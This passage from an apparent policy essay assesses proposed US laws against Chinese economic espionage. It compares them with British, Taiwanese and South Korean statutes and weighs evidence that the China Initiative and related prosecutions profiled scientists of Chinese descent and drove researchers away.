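| Shanghai talent programme | He applied around December 2023 | No date would have helped | There is no public evidence that it paid him |

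The two state bodies are the most likely to be designated, but the offence requires a payment. To catch Ding while he was copying files, the director of national intelligence would have had to designate Rongshu, an obscure private company, by spring 2023, months before Google noticed the copying.

The offence would better suit a large, long-running programme such as Thousand Talents, from which Xiaorong You hoped to win an award. ITIF also describes Yu Long, a United Technologies engineer whom the programme asked for work documents to support his application. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets. These cases are good evidence that talent programmes can encourage theft. But the New York Times reported in 2019 that about 600 recruits worked for American companies, and nobody knows how many stole anything.

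Designating a programme may also work only briefly. According to ITIF, China replaced Thousand Talents with a plan for "high-end foreign experts" after American investigators took an interest in it. The government would have to keep adding new names to the list, and prosecutors would have to show that a defendant knew the new programme was the old one under another name.

A rival bill, the Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act, would have solved the problem in Ding's case more directly. The bill makes domicile in China enough to qualify as a foreign instrumentality. Ding's company and Rongshu would both have qualified, so the date of his first contact with officials would not have mattered. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Cornyn, Cotton Introduce Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act* (2026), Senator John Cornyn justifies the domicile rule by saying that there are no private companies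 in China.

That is too sweeping. Cohen told the Senate that non-state companies produce much of China's innovation. The bill would also treat the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies, such as Tesla's in Shanghai, as instruments of the Chinese state, while a Chinese-run company incorporated in Singapore would not automatically count as one. The bill would make convictions easier by removing the distinction between stealing for a government and stealing for a business, but that distinction is why economic espionage carries a longer sentence.

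### Companies that knowingly benefit

Lyons would extend criminal liability to anyone who knowingly benefits from secrets acquired through economic espionage, such as companies that sell products based on the secrets, investors who fund the operation and firms that patent the stolen ideas. Current law already covers a company that receives or possesses files it knows are stolen, so the proposal would mainly add investors and business partners who never handle the files.

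The wording would have failed in Ding's case. After his acquittal on the espionage counts, an investor could argue that the files were not "acquired through economic espionage". Congress could avoid this by referring to any criminal theft of a trade secret. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the investor knew, and Ding's forged reference suggests he deceived MiraclePlus.

"Benefit" also needs a limit. Suppose a Chinese developer releases an open model it trained with a stolen method, and thousands of American companies build products on the model. Once a newspaper reports the theft, all of those companies could be knowingly benefiting from it. A narrower offence could apply to those who funded or arranged the theft, or who kept using the secret itself after receiving clear evidence that it was stolen.

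The House has preferred sanctions, passing the Economic Espionage Prevention Act by voice vote in May 2025. The bill would let the president deny visas and freeze the property of foreign companies that engage in economic espionage, according to WorldECR's *House passes bill to sanction foreign companies engaged in economic espionage* (2025). It then went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

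### A public register of state support

Lyons's Malign Foreign Interests Disclosure Act would require any entity operating in the United States to declare material support from a "country of concern". The Commerce Department would publish the declarations in a searchable register. A start-up could then check whether an investor's money came from a foreign state before accepting it.

The duty would cover state investment, loans and subsidies, including money that arrives through intermediaries. It would also cover technology agreements with state-linked bodies, any obligation to give data or technology to a foreign government, and participation in a talent programme by an officer, director or key employee. Lyons sets no ownership threshold, because companies can get round one with layers of subsidiaries.

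Without a threshold, the register could become too long to be useful. An American carmaker that received a local subsidy for a factory in China would have to register, as would most companies with a Chinese subsidiary subject to the 2017 intelligence law. A small firm searching the register would struggle to tell intelligence fronts from ordinary manufacturers. The fronts would also have the strongest reason to lie, although prosecutors might find a false declaration easier to prove than espionage.

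The register would not have warned Google about Ding, because Rongshu and Zhisuan operated in China. It would be more useful if it covered only state ownership, large state investments and contracts with military or intelligence bodies.

### Charles Lieber was already a criminal case

Lyons argues that his proposed offence would let prosecutors charge someone like Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who, he says, drew $50,000 a month from a university affiliated with the Chinese army. He says such conduct is currently a crime only if prosecutors can prove the theft of a specific trade secret. But prosecutors charged Lieber in 2020 and won a jury conviction in December 2021 without alleging that he stole a secret.

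Lieber was convicted of lying to federal authorities about his work for Wuhan University of Technology, filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses*. His contract provided up to $50,000 a month in salary, up to $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. The announcement does not mention the army, and the university is a civilian one under China's education ministry.

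The judge sentenced Lieber to the two days he had already spent in custody, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution, the IRS reported. Prosecutors had asked for 90 days in prison. The Fiji Times' *Ex-Harvard professor sentenced to 6 months house arrest for lying about China* notes that he denies wrongdoing. In 2025 he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, giving China more of his time than it had before the prosecution.

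The new offence would have applied to Lieber only if the government had designated the university or Thousand Talents by 2015, when his contract was still running. American officials paid the programme little attention at the time. Lyons could still fairly say that the sentence was light and that Lieber might have committed no crime if he had declared everything.

Lyons also says the offence would give employers the "hook" they need to dismiss staff who join talent programmes, though most American employers can already dismiss someone for an undisclosed second job. Since 2022, federal law has directed research agencies to exclude participants in "malign" foreign talent programmes from the projects they fund.

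### Britain's wider offences

Other countries have already adopted parts of what Lyons proposes.

| Law | Foreign link that prosecutors must prove | Prison term | Reach before the secret is taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, § 1831 | Intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Up to 15 years | Attempt and conspiracy |
| Britain, 2023 Act | The person acts for a foreign power or intends to benefit one | Up to 14 years for the trade secret offence | Preparation, and payments from foreign intelligence services |
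| Taiwan, 2022 amendments | The secret is for a foreign country or a body it controls, or for use abroad | 5 to 12 years, or 3 to 10 for use abroad | Attempt |
| South Korea, 2025 amendments | Knowledge that someone will use a national core technology abroad | At least 3 years | Brokering and solicitation |

Section 2 of Britain's *National Security Act 2023* makes it an offence to obtain, copy, keep or disclose a trade secret without authorisation if the conduct is linked to a foreign power. Defendants need not have known they lacked permission if they ought to have known. The owner need not have protected the information if one could reasonably expect it to be protected. An AI developer with poor security could therefore have a trade secret in Britain even if it might not have one in the United States. Foreign powers include governing parties, such as the Chinese Communist Party, but an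 ordinary state-owned company does not automatically count.

Section 17 is the closest existing law to Lyons's proposal. It carries up to 14 years in prison for accepting a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service and up to 10 for agreeing to accept one. But it excludes reasonable payment for lawful goods or services. The Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023) describes the offence as covering benefits with "no legitimate basis". Lyons's draft has no such exception, so it would treat a fair lecture fee the same as a bribe.

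Section 18 punishes preparation for several offences, including trade secret theft, with up to life in prison. That is a higher maximum than for the theft itself, which is hard to justify.

The UK government's *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) gives the home secretary a new power to designate a body if she reasonably believes it has been involved in activity such as espionage for a foreign power and considers designation necessary to protect the country. Parliament ordinarily has to approve the designation, and the body can appeal to a specialist tribunal. Anyone who takes a material benefit from a designated body, and knows or ought to know where it came from, faces up to 14 years in prison. The government can also list a designated body's aliases, which would help against a programme that changes its name.

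The government's example is a foreign state-backed company that facilitates espionage, so the power could cover the kind of business Lyons has in mind. But Al Jazeera's *UK to list Iran’s IRGC as ‘terror’ threat* reports that the first designations were of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, Russia's GRU Volunteer Corps and an Iran-backed group that claimed attacks on Jewish sites.

Recent prosecutions also concern other threats. In September 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man charged with assisting GRU Volunteer Corps* announced a case about alleged preparation for sabotage. A month later, police charged a member of the Royal Navy over protected information, according to Reuters' *UK police charge member of Royal Navy under National Security Act* (2026). No one appears to have been convicted of stealing a trade secret under the 2023 Act, so its value against economic espionage is still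 unknown.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan publishes a list of "national core key technologies", which includes the processes for making its most advanced chips. Since 2022, taking a trade secret in one of these technologies for a foreign country has carried a prison sentence and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about $3 million). If the offender gained more than that, the fine can be several times the gain. Taking such a secret for use outside Taiwan is a separate offence, which requires no link to a foreign state.

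Prosecutors brought the first major case in August 2025, about a month after searching the suspects' homes. They accused a former engineer at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, of getting two of its employees to give him files about its 2-nanometre process. He had moved to the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip-equipment company, and allegedly wanted to help it win more of TSMC's business. Prosecutors asked for sentences of 14, nine and seven years.

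In December, Taiwanese prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary and asked for a fine of NT$120 million. They did not need to prove that its managers had ordered the theft, because Taiwanese law can hold a company responsible if it failed to take proper steps to stop its employees. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that it had instructed anyone to obtain the files. This liability gives a company a reason to check what new employees bring with them. But it works only against companies with a business in Taiwan, and American prosecutors face the same limit in their own country.

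South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act also relies on a list of core technologies. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine for leaking a listed technology abroad to 6.5 billion won (nearly $5 million). Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, not that this was the defendant's purpose. The amendments also cover people who broker or solicit a leak, so recruiters can be prosecuted without every payment being a crime.

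Courts had imposed few prison sentences before then, despite the severe penalties. Of 33 trial judgments under the act in 2021, about 61% were acquittals and 27% were suspended sentences, according to the Federation of Korean Industries. Judges have since received tougher sentencing guidelines. In February 2025, a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese chipmaker.

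In Taiwan and South Korea, the offense depends on what the technology is and whether it will go abroad, so prosecutors don't have to prove the point that prosecutors failed to prove in Ding's case. A similar American law would need a list of protected technologies that is updated often enough for AI, where an important training method may be only months old. The law would also have to exclude published research and an engineer's general skills.

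### The China Initiative

The United States has already tried a broad campaign against Chinese economic espionage, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018. Prosecutors increasingly used it to charge academics who had failed to disclose Chinese posts or grants, often without alleging theft.

A December 2021 MIT Technology Review investigation found 77 China Initiative cases with 148 defendants. About 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. That share is low partly because some defendants were abroad and out of reach, so it does not mean that the rest were innocent. Xu's conviction was also part of the initiative.

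The academic cases went badly for prosecutors. In January 2022, they dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said he had found no decisions based on bias, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias.

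Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic charged under the initiative to go to trial. *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, describes how the case began. An FBI agent suspected that Hu belonged to Thousand Talents. Hu denied it in an interview in April 2018, and the agent believed him. The suspicion of economic espionage turned out to be unfounded, but the agent kept investigating and learned from Hu that he had NASA grants. Federal law bars NASA from funding joint work with China.

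In 2020, prosecutors charged Hu with fraud and false statements for hiding a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. He had left the post off his disclosure forms at the University of Tennessee, but he had sent colleagues at a NASA laboratory a letter from a scientist at the Beijing university, and his publications named both employers. The University of Tennessee had told staff in its training material that it did not regard its faculty as "entities of China". The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on all six counts, finding no evidence that he meant to cheat NASA.

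### Evidence of profiling

In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), law professor Andrew Kim studied court records for 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015 and inferred their ethnicity from their names. The share with Chinese names rose from 17% before 2009 to 52% afterwards. Prosecutors never proved espionage or another serious crime against 21% of defendants with Chinese names, compared with 11% of those with Western names. When convicted, defendants with Chinese names also received sentences about twice as long.

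The growing share of Chinese defendants is weak evidence of bias, since China may have been behind more of the thefts. The difference in failed cases is more troubling, because it suggests that investigators acted on weaker evidence when the suspect was Chinese. But a dropped case doesn't prove innocence, and with fewer than 200 defendants, a handful of different outcomes would change the percentages. Longer sentences may partly reflect more serious charges.

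### Scientists who leave or stop applying

The effect on people who were never charged may be larger. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent from December 2021 to March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. The team recruited respondents partly through an Asian American scholars' group, so frightened academics may have been more likely to answer.

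The team also tracked scientists through the addresses on their papers. Annual departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after the initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and generous Chinese research funding probably explain part of the increase, so the initiative's effect is uncertain.

In AI, the potential loss is large because so many top researchers at American institutions come from Chinese universities. Most have stayed so far. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025. But this group had already built careers in the United States, and the figure gives little idea of how many younger researchers decided not to come.

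A researcher who moves to Beijing can lawfully use her experience of training models in her new job. If a new offence prevented a few thefts but led a few dozen such researchers to move there, Chinese developers might well gain from it.

British universities have begun to warn staff about the wider offences in UK law. The University of Cambridge's guidance, *National Security Act 2023*, tells researchers that the act could affect their collaborations and commercial work. Cohen recommends "smart openness", with rules that vary by field, institution and kind of collaboration. This would allow tight controls on work with a military laboratory without restricting published mathematics.

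### Payment without association

Lyons anticipates the charge of profiling and says his proposed offence targets the financial transaction, "not association, not membership, not speech". Targeting payments is better than investigating people for their relatives, travel or co-authors. A published list would also give researchers clearer warning than the disclosure forms and NASA rule in Hu's case did.

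But Hu was paid for his association. His contract gave him about 30,000 yuan ($4,700) a month, depending on the time he worked, for at least two months a year in Beijing. If the government had designated his Chinese university and Hu had known it, a court could have convicted him under Lyons's offence for accepting his wages. The judge's reasons for acquitting him would have been irrelevant, because the offence would not require fraud or harm. It would reduce failed prosecutions partly by criminalising harmless conduct.

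It would also not change how investigators choose suspects. They would have to look for payments, mostly from Chinese organisations, and would probably start with scientists who have Chinese links, as the agent did with Hu. Someone can lose a job over an unfounded suspicion long before a court examines the evidence.

Congress could answer more of the objection by exempting reasonable payment for lawful work, as Britain does, and requiring proof that the defendant knew of the designation. It could also limit designation to bodies shown to have a role in espionage and let a court review the evidence. The offence would then cover an engineer who took a secret retainer from an intelligence front, but not a professor who taught a summer course. The government could try this without a new law by using its existing sanctions powers against one well-documented recruitment programme and authorising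 ordinary payments for teaching and research.
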